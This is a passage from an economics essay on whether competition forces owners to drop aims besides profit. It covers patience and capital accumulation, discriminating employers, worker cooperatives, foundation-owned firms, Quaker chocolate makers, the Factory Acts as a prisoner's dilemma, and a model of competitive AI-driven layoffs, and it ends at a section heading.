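In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would divide society into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and everyone else living at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that earn wages, own capital and cannot borrow against their future wages. Once such an economy has settled down, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

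The rate of return causes this. Suppose one household saves whenever capital earns more than 3 per cent, and another only when it earns more than 5 per cent. If capital earns 6 per cent, both save. As capital becomes more plentiful, its return falls. At 4 per cent, the patient household still saves, but the impatient one has begun to spend its capital. When the return settles at 3 per cent, the impatient household has only its wages left.

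Blume and Easley also found that if two firm owners both maximise profit and earn similar returns in the long run, patience alone decides which of them survives. An owner who maximises profit can still be driven out of the market because he wants to spend the money sooner.

In Ramsey's account, the impatient household sells its capital because it prefers to spend the money. Nobody has to undersell anyone or go bankrupt, and the household would be worse off by its own standards if it had to save like its neighbour. Blume and Easley say much the same about their vanishing capitalist, who is following the plan he likes best even as the other owner drives him out. In both cases an owner is displaced without being forced to act against his own preferences, though the loss may trouble the household's grandchildren more than the household itself.

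### Losing a share without losing money

Much of this takes a very long time, and an owner can fall behind competitors for generations without becoming poorer. Suppose two owners start with £10,000 each and earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests all her income. The other spends a fifth of his on cottages for his workers and reinvests the rest, so his capital grows by 4 per cent a year.

| After | His capital | Her capital | His share of the total |
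|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | £10,000 | £10,000 | 50% |
| 50 years | £71,000 | £115,000 | 38% |
| 100 years | £505,000 | £1,315,000 | 28% |
| 200 years | £25.5 million | £173 million | 13% |

After a century, he is about 50 times richer than when he started but holds only about 28 per cent of their joint wealth. He has spent roughly £124,000 on cottages and can now spend another £5,000 every year. He has never made a loss, so he succeeds by Alchian's standard. But if they both continue, his share will shrink towards zero.

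As with the spinner who consumed his whole surplus, the smaller share matters only if he wants influence beyond his own mill, for example to outbid her for land or win a vote in a company they both own. Competition has displaced him from part of his position in the economy, but he still has his mill. It has not constrained him either, since in this example he could keep spending on cottages for another hundred years.

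An owner whose share is falling fails only if something else makes size necessary, such as the rising minimum of capital that Marx said a business needs. If that minimum rises by 5 per cent a year and the owner's capital by only 4 per cent, he falls below it after about 72 years if he starts with twice the minimum. If the minimum rises by 3 per cent, his capital grows faster than it does, so he can keep spending his one percentage point indefinitely.

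The example also assumes that both owners earn the same return. If better housing attracts better spinners and raises his return to 6 per cent, he can pay for the cottages and still keep up with her. But if her larger mill lets her spin more cheaply, he falls behind faster than the table shows.

She also has to reinvest everything for a hundred years, which no one person can do, so her children and grandchildren must be as determined as she was despite growing up much richer. Wesley and Aikin both described how wealth changed the habits of successful families. If her heirs began to spend two percentage points of their return after the first century, while his went on spending one, his family would catch up after about another 99 years.

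## What happens to firms whose owners want something besides profit?

In models of market selection, an owner can pursue aims besides profit as long as he has some way to cover their cost, such as unusual patience or a product nobody else makes. Economists and sociologists have studied how real owners fare, looking at employers who refused to hire certain people, workers who ran their own firms, and foundations that owned companies. Historians have studied firms run by members of a small religious group. In every case it matters how much money the aim cost the firm, because an aim that costs nothing gives competitors no advantage.

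### Employers who pay to discriminate

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated racial prejudice as a taste that an employer pays to indulge. An employer who avoids black workers has to pay more for white workers to do the same job, or lose income in some other way. This employer's motives are very different from those of one who pays generous wages out of kindness, but both give up profit for something they want.

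Suppose the master-spinner, who spends £2,000 a year on wages, could hire equally good workers from a group he dislikes for £1,800. His prejudice costs him £200 a year, which he can easily afford out of a profit of £2,000. If rivals bring the price of yarn down until he only breaks even, an employer without the prejudice still makes £200. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run.

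But the £200 depends on the disliked workers being cheaper, and they are cheaper because too few employers will hire them. Once enough unprejudiced mills compete for these workers, their wages rise to the usual level, and the prejudiced spinner can keep avoiding them at no cost. Competition could therefore close the wage gap but leave some of the prejudice in place.

In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) tested Arrow's prediction using the results of an earlier experiment. In 2004 she and her colleagues had sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The researchers chose men of similar age, appearance and manner, and gave them equivalent invented CVs. White applicants received a callback or a job offer 31 per cent of the time, Latino applicants 25 per cent and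 black applicants 15 per cent.

Pager found 139 of these employers in a business database and checked which had disappeared from it by 2010, after the financial crisis had closed an unusual number of firms. Of the 33 that had shown evidence of discriminating against the black applicant, 12 (36 per cent) had disappeared, compared with 18 (17 per cent) of the other 106. The difference remained when she allowed for the size, sales and industry of each business.

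These numbers are small. If eight of the discriminating employers had closed instead of twelve, their failure rate would have been only 24 per cent. Each employer was also tested with just one set of applications, so some of the 33 may have passed over the black applicant by chance, although such random errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and Pager suggested that people who hire this way may also make poor decisions about investment and finance. She did not conclude that discrimination had closed the firms.

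Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner's *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2009) compared the share of women employed at each of a set of Austrian start-ups with the average for its industry, and took a very low share as a sign of prejudice. Firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. Firms with unusually high shares lasted about as long as those in the middle, as one would expect if prejudice reduced neither group's profits. The published version, *Competition and gender prejudice* (2014), adds that competition within an industry drove prejudiced firms out faster.

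Some start-ups that began with few women were displaced, but those that survived hired more women over time. Weber and Zulehner's evidence is about hiring, so we cannot tell from it what the owners thought. Some owners may still have disliked employing women but could no longer afford to avoid it, in which case competition constrained them. Others may have avoided women because they thought women would do the work badly, and then found that they were wrong. Those owners corrected a mistake about their business, and their values may not have changed.

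More profitable firms do not always displace their less profitable rivals. Pager describes a 2002 study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, which found that American manufacturing plants employing more women were more profitable, especially if they had market power. But data on plant growth and changes of ownership over five years did not show these plants displacing their rivals. Five years may be too short to see this, or the owners of the more profitable plants may not have used the extra money to expand, in which case they would have put little pressure on prejudiced rivals.

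### Do cooperatives have to behave like capitalists?

A worker cooperative is a firm that its workers own and control, usually with one vote each. The workers may want more equal pay than an ordinary firm offers, or a promise that nobody will lose their job in a slump. In *Reform or Revolution*, the Polish-German Marxist Rosa Luxemburg argued that competition would prevent this. To survive in a capitalist market, she wrote, a firm must intensify work, adjust the working day to demand, and hire and dismiss people as the market requires. Members of a cooperative would therefore have to play "the role of capitalist entrepreneur" towards themselves.

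Luxemburg concluded that cooperatives usually either turn into purely capitalist enterprises (constraint) or dissolve (displacement). She made an exception for those that sell to a consumers' cooperative, because its members give them an assured market. But she thought this could work only for food and other everyday goods sold locally, not in textiles, mining or shipbuilding.

If competition forces cooperatives to dissolve, they should close sooner than other firms. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) examined this with social security records for 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, 223 of them worker-managed. About 40 per cent of the worker-managed firms closed during the period, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

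Legal differences could explain part of this gap. Uruguayan cooperatives need at least six members, while most conventional firms start with fewer than six workers, and very small firms fail more often. Cooperatives also pay no employer's payroll tax on their members' wages. Burdín therefore left out the smallest firms and allowed for the difference in tax. At any given age, a worker-managed firm was still 29 per cent less likely to close than a conventional one. In separate estimates for each sector, worker-managed firms had a clear advantage only in services. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport, where firms need more equipment.

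Cooperatives' survival advantage was, if anything, slightly larger in Uruguay's boom of 2004–2007 than in its economic crisis of 1999–2002. If the advantage came from workers keeping failing firms open because they had no other jobs to go to, it should have been greatest during the crisis.

Burdín's evidence also goes against Luxemburg's prediction about dismissals. Uruguayan cooperatives kept employment steadier than other firms and let pay vary more. Steadier employment statistically accounted for about a third of their survival advantage. Sharing a fall in income lets members keep experienced colleagues, which may protect the firm as well as the members.

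Cooperatives may also last longer because of the people and money they start with. Mirabel (2025), in *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms*, found that French worker-owned firms outlived conventional ones, but most of the advantage disappeared when he compared firms with similar initial capital, size and founders. It remained in sectors that need little capital or specialised knowledge. Cooperatives are therefore about as durable as similar conventional firms, which is still more durable than Luxemburg expected.

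### Who pays for workplace democracy?

Members of a cooperative can keep it going by accepting less money, just as a generous mill owner can keep his mill going by living plainly. Dean (2024) studied Uruguayan companies that had failed under ordinary owners and reopened under their workers, in *Worker takeovers*. Ten years after opening, about 60 per cent of these takeovers were still in business, compared with 37 per cent of other worker-managed firms and 10 per cent of conventional firms. But workers at the takeovers earned about a fifth less than people elsewhere.

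Worker control does not explain all of this difference in pay. People who lose their jobs when a firm fails often earn less in their next job. When Dean compared the takeover workers with others whose employers had failed, looking only at firms founded since 1996, the difference in pay was close to zero. The takeovers had also lost many of their most skilled people. On average, only about 26 per cent of the best-paid fifth of the old workforce joined the new firm.

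A firm's survival can also depend on outside funding. Between 2013 and 2015, a Uruguayan public fund lent $70 million to 20 worker-managed firms, 18 of them takeovers. By 2018 only four of the firms had closed, but the fund had lost $65 million. These loans came too late to affect Dean's figures on survival, but they illustrate Friedman's exception for businesses that receive resources from outside.

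*Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) studies Italian firms that were bought by their employees. Because troubled firms are more likely to be for sale, it compares each buyout with similar firms that restructured in the same year but kept conventional owners. The two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand.

| Estimated effect of a worker buyout | Change | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
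|---|---|---|
| Average base wage | −9% | Yes |
| Average pay including a share of profits | +2.4% | No |
| Wage near the top of the firm (90th percentile) | −12.7% | Yes |
| Wage in the middle | −5.5% | Yes |
| Wage near the bottom (10th percentile) | −3.5% | Yes |
| Value added per worker | +14% | No |
| Assets per worker | −21% | No |

The members used their control to narrow the gap between high and low wages, including among people who had worked there before the buyout, and were more likely to do without a layer of managers. Everyone took a lower base wage, but a share of the profits made up for it on average. Benveniste treats the 2.4 per cent as an upper limit on the gain in total pay.

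He found no evidence that the firms became less productive. The evidence on investment is less reassuring, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 21 per cent fall in assets per worker, which would be large. A firm with too little equipment may survive for years before better-equipped rivals can undersell it.

Economists have long expected cooperatives to invest too little, because a member who cannot sell his stake gains little from equipment that will outlast his membership. Italian law counters this by requiring worker cooperatives to put at least 30 per cent of their profits into a reserve that members may not withdraw, and by taxing that money lightly or not at all. The research review *What do we know about worker co-operatives?* found that cooperatives retain a larger share of their profits than other businesses. They may share pay more equally than capitalist firms and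 still accumulate as much.

### Conversion and the cooperatives nobody founded

A cooperative can turn into an ordinary firm without pressure from competitors. Suppose ten members make a profit of £1,000 a year after wages, or £100 each. They double the business, which requires ten more workers and brings the profit to £2,000. If they admit the newcomers as members, everyone still receives £100, but if they hire them as employees, the original ten receive £200 each. Dean credits the economist Avner Ben-Ner with arguing that successful cooperatives tend to replace members with hired workers for this reason.

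Members who do this are giving up equality for money their business doesn't need to survive. They may have cared about equality less than they thought, or stopped caring once it became expensive. Conversion does not explain why Burdín's cooperatives survived, because his result held when he excluded those that had come to rely heavily on hired employees.

Worker-managed firms made up less than 1 per cent of Burdín's sample. *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (Olsen, 2013) argues that cooperatives are rare because people start so few of them, not because they fail more often. Workers usually have little wealth and find it hard to borrow. A person with a good business idea may prefer to keep the gains, and a group of workers may struggle to organise itself. Olsen thinks these barriers don't fully explain why so few cooperatives are started, since workers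 could avoid most of them by taking over existing firms.

A low number of cooperatives is therefore weak evidence that competition has overridden anybody's aims. Constraint, displacement and change of values all happen to people who already own something. When someone who wants a democratic workplace can't find the capital to start one, the economy has fewer such workplaces, but that person hasn't lost a position to competitors.

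### Companies that belong to a foundation

Charitable foundations control Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. In a typical case, a founder gives his shares to a foundation whose charter obliges it to preserve the company. The foundation spends its dividends on science, art or other good causes. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Schroeder, 2026) describes such companies as having little personal profit motive, long horizons and no pressure from takeovers. One might expect their managers to become complacent and their rivals to overtake them.

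*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned firms in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other firms. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond age 40, compared with 10 per cent for other firms.

This comparison is biased in favour of foundation-owned firms, because founders usually give a company away once it is mature, and a firm that failed after five years never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. Founders may still have chosen foundations for the companies they expected to last. The foundation-owned firms were also larger, with an average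 of 817 employees against 38.

The advantage over family firms was smaller. After allowing for size and performance, Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how often firms closed or merged into another company. Committed owners may help a firm last, whether they want to support a charity or provide for their descendants.

Foundation-owned firms also kept larger reserves. Their own capital covered 52 per cent of their assets on average, compared with 42 per cent at other firms. They resemble the cautious firms in Dutta and Radner's model, which Thomsen and colleagues cite. But a company may have to turn down good investments if its foundation will neither borrow nor share control.

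A foundation that owns a company can give its dividends to charity without making the company less competitive, since a dividend costs a brewery the same whether its shareholders spend it on yachts or laboratories. The foundation gives up profit at the company only if it accepts a lower return, for example by keeping an inefficient plant open.

The evidence suggests that most of these firms give up little financially. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable, but that success depends on good governance, which not every foundation has. In a study of listed companies from 2003 to 2020, summarized in Copenhagen Business School's *Research*, foundation-owned firms had better environmental and social ratings than comparable firms and did not sacrifice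 financial returns.

Foundation ownership can even reduce a company's borrowing costs. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that banks offer listed foundation-owned companies better loan terms than companies controlled by families or institutional investors. Banks may consider a company safer to lend to when its owner cannot take the profits and leave, much as Franklin's creditors trusted a hard-working debtor.

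Foundations have paid for some of this research. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind their Danish study. The Carlsberg Foundation supports a further project, described in its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. Independent studies would be worth having, though the funding doesn't make the findings wrong.

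A foundation can let its company raise money by selling shares without losing control of it. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's share capital until 2007, when it changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up part of its claim on the profits but kept control, unlike the mill owner who lost control of his company by selling ordinary shares to expand.

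The foundation's control of Novo Nordisk did not protect the company's employees from competition. In September 2025, as the American company Eli Lilly gained on it in the market for obesity drugs, Novo Nordisk announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs. The foundation's main purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support scientific and humanitarian work, so the cuts are an example of competition constraining the foundation only if it also valued those jobs for their own sake.

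### The Quaker chocolate makers

Quakers, one of the ascetic Protestant groups Weber discussed, founded three of Britain's leading chocolate firms: Fry, Cadbury and Rowntree. Richard and George Cadbury took over their father's struggling cocoa business in Birmingham in 1861. They moved production to a country site at Bournville in 1879, and George later built a village there and handed it to a trust in 1900. In York, Joseph Rowntree put much of his fortune into three trusts in 1904, and his company introduced a pension scheme two years later.

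These owners' principles were sometimes compatible with profit. The Cadbury brothers rescued their business partly by selling pure cocoa when manufacturers commonly mixed it with starch. George's son Edward wrote in *Experiments in Industrial Organization* (1912) that business efficiency and the welfare of employees were two sides of the same problem. If he was right, at least some of the spending on workers paid for itself.

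Avoiding cocoa produced by forced labour was harder. In 1901 William Cadbury heard that planters on the Portuguese island of São Tomé, a major source of the company's cocoa, were using workers who were slaves in all but name. The company investigated and pressed for reform, but kept buying from the island until 1909, when Fry and Rowntree joined it in a boycott.

Competition may explain the delay, since a firm might have had to pay more for cocoa than its rivals if it alone stopped buying from the island. But the Cadburys argued that they would have more influence over the planters if they remained customers. If they believed this, they may have been acting on their values, however mistakenly. They were also developing another supply in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, which made the eventual boycott easier.

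Competition did change how the firms did business. Joseph Rowntree distrusted heavy advertising. In the 1930s, after his death, his company was losing ground to Cadbury's milk chocolate and recovered with widely advertised brands such as KitKat. The managers who made this change may never have shared his distrust of advertising, so they were not necessarily acting against their own values.

Cadbury and Rowntree lost their independence through takeovers, not through failure in the chocolate market. Cadbury merged with Fry in 1919, listed its shares on the stock exchange in 1962 and merged with the drinks company Schweppes in 1969, the same year Rowntree merged with the toffee maker Mackintosh. Nestlé bought Rowntree in 1988 and the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010, in both cases largely because the brands were valuable. By 2010 the Cadbury family owned only a small part of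 the company. Cadbury's chairman, Roger Carr, later said that hedge funds and other short-term investors came to hold about 30 per cent of the shares during Kraft's bid.

The families lost control of profitable firms through the sale of shares. They had gradually given up votes in exchange for money, until a bidder needed to persuade only the other shareholders.

Even before the takeover, Cadbury's managers had made decisions that the founders might have disliked. In 2007 they announced plans to close the old Fry factory at Somerdale, near Bristol, and move production to Poland, where costs were lower. Kraft said during its bid that it expected to keep Somerdale open, but it abandoned the idea within days of winning.

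It is much harder to say how much the loss of faith contributed. Many descendants of Quaker business families left the Quakers, and the professional managers who joined the companies had often never been Quakers. Relatives who no longer shared the founders' beliefs may have been more willing to sell, but those who kept the faith could also have sold to divide an inheritance fairly or give the money away.

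### How much worse than its rivals can a firm be?

Firms in the same industry can differ widely in productivity. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical, narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, researchers had found a ratio of more than five to one. The differences also tend to persist from year to year, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove every firm with higher costs than its rivals.

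An owner's other aims can cost little compared with a gap of this size. Wages are a fifth of the master-spinner's costs, so paying a tenth more than the going wage raises his total costs by only 2 per cent. A spinner with a well-run mill could do this for decades and still produce more cheaply than most of his competitors, but one with a badly run mill might not last a year.

Some of the measured gap reflects differences in price rather than efficiency. Researchers often have to measure output by its value, so a plant can look more productive because it charges more. Its customers may prefer its product or have no other supplier nearby. But for an owner with other aims, higher prices are as useful as lower costs, since both leave him money to spend.

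The gap is also narrower where competition is stronger. Syverson (2004) studied American makers of ready-mixed concrete, which sets too quickly to be transported far. He found that where many plants were close together and builders could easily switch suppliers, average productivity was higher and very unproductive plants were rarer. The owner of the only plant in a remote district may be able to keep habits that would put him out of business in a large city.

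### What managers do when nobody can take over the company

Managers also face pressure from investors who could buy their company and replace them. In the second half of the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, typically by making the buyer wait several years before merging with the company it had acquired. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller used these laws to study what managers did when they had less reason to fear a takeover.

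Giroud and Mueller found that profitability fell significantly after the laws passed in industries with little competition. Wages, input costs and overheads rose in those industries, which they interpreted as managers choosing a "quiet life" by avoiding hard bargaining with workers and suppliers. They found no significant effect in competitive industries, presumably because managers there still had to keep costs down to retain customers.

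These results suggest that controlling a company's votes protects an owner's aims only if the company also earns enough to pay for them. The Cadbury heirs had a profitable company but had sold most of their votes. A baker who owns every share in her shop but barely covers the rent has little money to spend on other aims.

The study gives less direct evidence about owners than about managers, who were spending the shareholders' money and may have had no aim beyond comfort. The laws may also have mattered less than Giroud and Mueller assumed. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry pointed out in 2018 that companies already had other takeover defences, and that court decisions had changed how well these worked around the same time.

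## Can owners escape the pressure by agreement or by law?

An owner who can't pursue one of his aims while his competitors ignore it may be able to pursue it if they all have to follow the same rule. In 1863 a group of English manufacturers asked for such a rule, and Marx cited their request as evidence for the coercive laws of competition.

Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for Parliament to pass a law against working children long hours. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the practice, but that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" between manufacturers. Marx cited the petition in a footnote to his claim that the treatment of workers does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist.

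### The potters' choice as a game

Economists would call the potters' problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by choosing a certain option whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody chose it.

Suppose a town has two potteries that employ children. If both work the children the same hours, each pottery makes £1,000 a year, because competition passes any savings from longer hours on to customers. If only one works them long hours, it takes customers from the other and makes £1,400, while the other makes £400. Suppose also that each owner would give up £200 a year to avoid working children such long hours. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one owner.

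| | The other keeps short hours | The other works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps short hours | £1,000 | £400 |
| He works long hours | £1,200 | £800 |

Long hours are worth more to him in both columns. The other potter is in the same position, so both work the children long hours and end up with £800, though both would prefer the £1,000.

Now suppose the law fines a potter £500 a year for working long hours. If the other potter keeps short hours, long hours are worth £700 to him and short hours £1,000. If the other works long hours, long hours are worth £300 to him and short hours £400. Both potters therefore keep short hours, and neither pays the fine. Each is £200 better off than before, so an owner can sensibly ask for a law that restricts him.

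An owner with stronger principles might not need the law. If he were willing to give up more than £600 a year to spare the children, he would keep short hours whatever his rival did, though he would make only £400. Marx reports that Messrs Cooksley of Bristol, who made nails and chains, voluntarily adopted the rules of the Factory Acts. They then complained that neighbouring works enticed their boys to work there after six in the evening. They objected partly out of self-interest, because the extra work used up some of the boys' strength, "of which we ought to have the full benefit".

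### Why agreements break down

Competitors who deal with each other year after year can sometimes keep an agreement without a law. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on dilemmas of this kind, examines when the threat of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Suppose each potter promises to keep short hours until the other breaks the agreement, and then to work long hours for good. Breaking it gains a potter £200 in the first year and costs him £200 in every later year. He will keep his word if he values next year's money more than half as much as this year's. If he values it nine-tenths as much, cheating pays only if he can hide it for at least seven years.

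Two neighbours might therefore trust each other. The 26 firms had a harder problem, because they also competed with potteries that had not signed the petition. If one small pottery cheated, the rest could retaliate only by going back to long hours, which would hurt them more than the cheating did. But if they did nothing, other firms would have a reason to cheat too.

Owners can keep an agreement and still compete in ways it doesn't cover. When cotton became expensive, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. According to Marx, the richer firms, which combined spinning with weaving, used the fall in output to extend their own business and made great profits at the expense of small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to contribute money. The agreement limited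 hours but not the size of a firm, so the richer firms competed by growing.

### What the Factory Acts did to the potteries

The Factory Acts began with textile mills and limited the hours of children, young people and women. Parliament extended them to the potteries in 1864. Some pottery manufacturers had asked for a law, but Marx recalls that no manufacturers had protested more loudly that the nature of their work made such limits impossible. Within sixteen months, he writes, every "impossibility" had vanished. The potteries began to make slip, a liquid clay mixture, by pressure instead of evaporation, and dried their ware in new stoves that used less fuel.

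The cost of making earthenware did not rise. Exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. Those years fell during the American Civil War, so a general recovery in trade may explain part of the increase. Owners also cleaned more than 200 workshops, many for the first time in 20 years.

A single pottery could have saved fuel with better stoves before 1864, whatever its rivals did. The potters may not have looked for new methods until the law gave them a reason to, in which case competition constrained them less than they believed. Other owners were dishonest about how the law would affect them. In 1833 the silk manufacturers said they would have to stop work if they could not employ children of any age for ten hours a day. This claim won them an exemption, but Marx reports that a later investigation found it to be a deliberate lie.

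The Acts also favoured large firms. Shorter hours required more machinery, larger buildings and extra stoves, so Marx concluded that the Acts hastened "the decline of the small masters, and the concentration of capital". Suppose the new equipment costs £500 for a pottery of any size. A firm with £10,000 of capital that earns 20 per cent a year can pay for it with three months' profit, but a potter with £500 would have to double his capital.

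Marx gave a more extreme example. English doctors agreed that people working continuously indoors each needed at least 500 cubic feet of space. He thought a law requiring this would put thousands of small employers out of business at once, and that this was why factory legislation had reached a deadlock. A rule that frees large owners from competitive pressure can therefore put small ones out of business, including some who agree with its purpose.

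This makes the Staffordshire petition harder to interpret. The 26 firms may have cared about the children, but a large pottery could have signed the petition just to burden its smaller rivals. The government's commission on children's employment argued both that exempting small workshops would be unfair to larger employers and that it would encourage more of the places with the worst conditions.

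Owners did not usually ask for such laws either. Marx attributed the Factory Acts to a long struggle by workers, which most manufacturers resisted. The game explains why an owner might welcome such a law, but other people may have to fight to get it passed.

### When a fine is not enough

A law changes an owner's choice only if he expects to be penalised for breaking it. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without paying for officials to enforce them, and they had little effect. Later Acts provided inspectors, who reported that some mill owners weighed the small fines against their chance of escaping them and found that it was still profitable to break the law. Marx notes that one owner told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would be worth £1,000 a year to him. Coal mines were even harder to supervise. In 1865 there were 12 inspectors for 3,217 mines, and one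 mine owner calculated that they could visit each mine only once in ten years.

Suppose a potter who works children long hours has only an even chance of paying the £500 fine. His expected loss is £250, which is more than the £200 he gains from long hours when his rival obeys the law, but less than the £400 he gains when his rival does not. He will obey if he expects his rival to obey, and otherwise he will break the law. J. Simpson, a paper-box maker in London, described a similar worry, though no law yet limited his hours. After closing for the night, he always felt restless for fear that others were working later and taking his orders. He told the commission he would sign any petition for a law.

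Simple rules are easier to enforce. Some mill owners moved workers in and out over a fifteen-hour day so that inspectors couldn't tell how long each had worked. In 1850 Parliament required women and young people to work within the same twelve hours, usually from six to six, and to take their meals at the same time. An inspector who found them working at seven in the evening could then tell that the law had been broken without knowing when they had started.

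### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar problem for firms that replace workers with AI. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss when he spends less, because he also bought from its competitors.

Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $100 a day and AI can do his job for $60, so replacing him saves $40 a day. He makes up a quarter of his lost income through a new job or benefits, and he spends 80 per cent of whatever he earns on these firms' products. His spending therefore falls by $60 a day, which costs each firm $6 in sales. The firm that replaced him gains $34, while the other nine lose $54 between them. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $40 and loses $60 in sales. Even if its managers foresee this, each firm will still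 replace all its workers, because it gains $34 from each replacement whatever the other firms do.

More generally, let *s* be the saving per job, *ℓ* the sales that all the firms together lose, and *N* the number of firms. A firm gains by automating a job if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, but the firms gain as a group only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that each further job is harder to automate than the last, and use *k* for how quickly this cost rises. Firms then automate a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of their jobs, while (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* would maximise their joint profit, as long as both shares lie between zero and one. The gap is

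*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

and it grows with the number of competitors. Suppose AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 per cent of lost wages. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them.

An agreement among five of the ten firms would not help. Those five would bear only $30 of each $60 loss, so they would gain by automating even if they pooled their profits. Seven firms would bear $42, so they would do better as a group by not automating, but each could gain $34 for every job it automated if it broke the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily check how much a rival has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so later retaliation does not undo the damage.

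They find that a tax on each automated job can solve the problem if it equals the loss that automating the job causes other firms, which is $54 in the example. A firm that replaced a worker would save $40 but pay the tax and lose $6 in sales. If AI became cheap enough to save $80, the firm would still gain $20 by using it, and the firms as a group would also gain $20. The government can demand payroll and purchasing records that a competitor could not see.

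A tax on profits would not change the decision to replace a worker, because a firm that keeps three-quarters of a $34 gain is still better off. A universal basic income would support workers' living standards, but if everyone received the same amount, replacing a worker would remain just as profitable.

### What the result depends on

The trap arises only if displaced workers lose income. If they all found equally well-paid jobs, their spending would not fall. If they found better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little, because each would receive only part of the benefit from the workers' extra spending.

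The result also depends on owners spending less of their extra profit than workers would have spent of the lost wages. In the basic model, owners buy nothing from the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them buy some of its products, the gap narrows, but it closes only if owners spend a large enough share of the savings. In the ten-firm example, even spending all of the savings would not be enough, because $40 in savings cannot replace $60 in lost spending. But an owner who accumulates also spends on buildings, machines and wages, which gives other firms customers. The model largely leaves this out because it covers one industry in one period.

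The trap may therefore be less general than its name suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough to cause the falling profits they predict, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly.

The owners in this model want only profit, and competition keeps them from earning as much as they could. An owner who also wanted to keep his workers would keep them if each was worth more than $34 a day to him. But if each of his nine rivals replaced one worker, he would lose $54 in sales with no saving to offset it.

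### Is this Marx in modern terms?

An essay in the newsletter Unpopular Front describes the paper's idea as Marx's "coercive competition put in the language of conventional economics". The comparison fits in one important respect, since each firm acts sensibly yet all end up worse off. But the essay also points out that the concern about wages and spending is closer to the economist John Maynard Keynes than to Marx.

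The pressure also works differently. In Marx's workshop example, rivals undersell a producer who keeps the old method. In the basic version of The AI Layoff Trap, a firm that keeps its workers loses no customers to its rivals, but the workers its rivals lay off buy less from every firm. A later version, in which AI also raises output, is closer to Marx. A firm that automates more than its rivals takes a larger share of the market, so all of them automate further, and none ends up with a larger share.

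Unpopular Front considers a tax on automated jobs too mild and argues that society should coordinate investment. It draws on the economist James Crotty, who held that firms often make large investments they doubt will pay off, for fear that rivals will invest first. The tax would only partly address this fear, since a company could build too many data centres without replacing any of its own workers.

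### Rivals in other countries

A national law does not bind foreign competitors, but the Factory Acts did not ruin the English cotton industry. Marx quotes an 1855 inspector's report that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones, yet English industry under the Acts grew rapidly between 1853 and 1860. English mills were presumably productive enough to compete despite a shorter day. A less productive country might have lost more of its trade.

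Laws on working time have also had a lasting effect on the hours people work in modern Europe. Dasdan cites a 2005 study by Alberto Alesina and colleagues that attributed most of the gap between European and American working hours to European labour regulations.

AI may be easier to move abroad than a cotton mill. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if one country taxed automation, companies might automate elsewhere, and they suggest an international agreement or a border charge like those used in carbon policy. Dasdan is pessimistic about agreements on AI development and judges conditions less favourable, on most of eight points, than they were for successful arms control. This assessment is qualitative, but governments do face the same difficulty as the potters, with no Parliament above them to bind them all.

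### Monopoly as an escape

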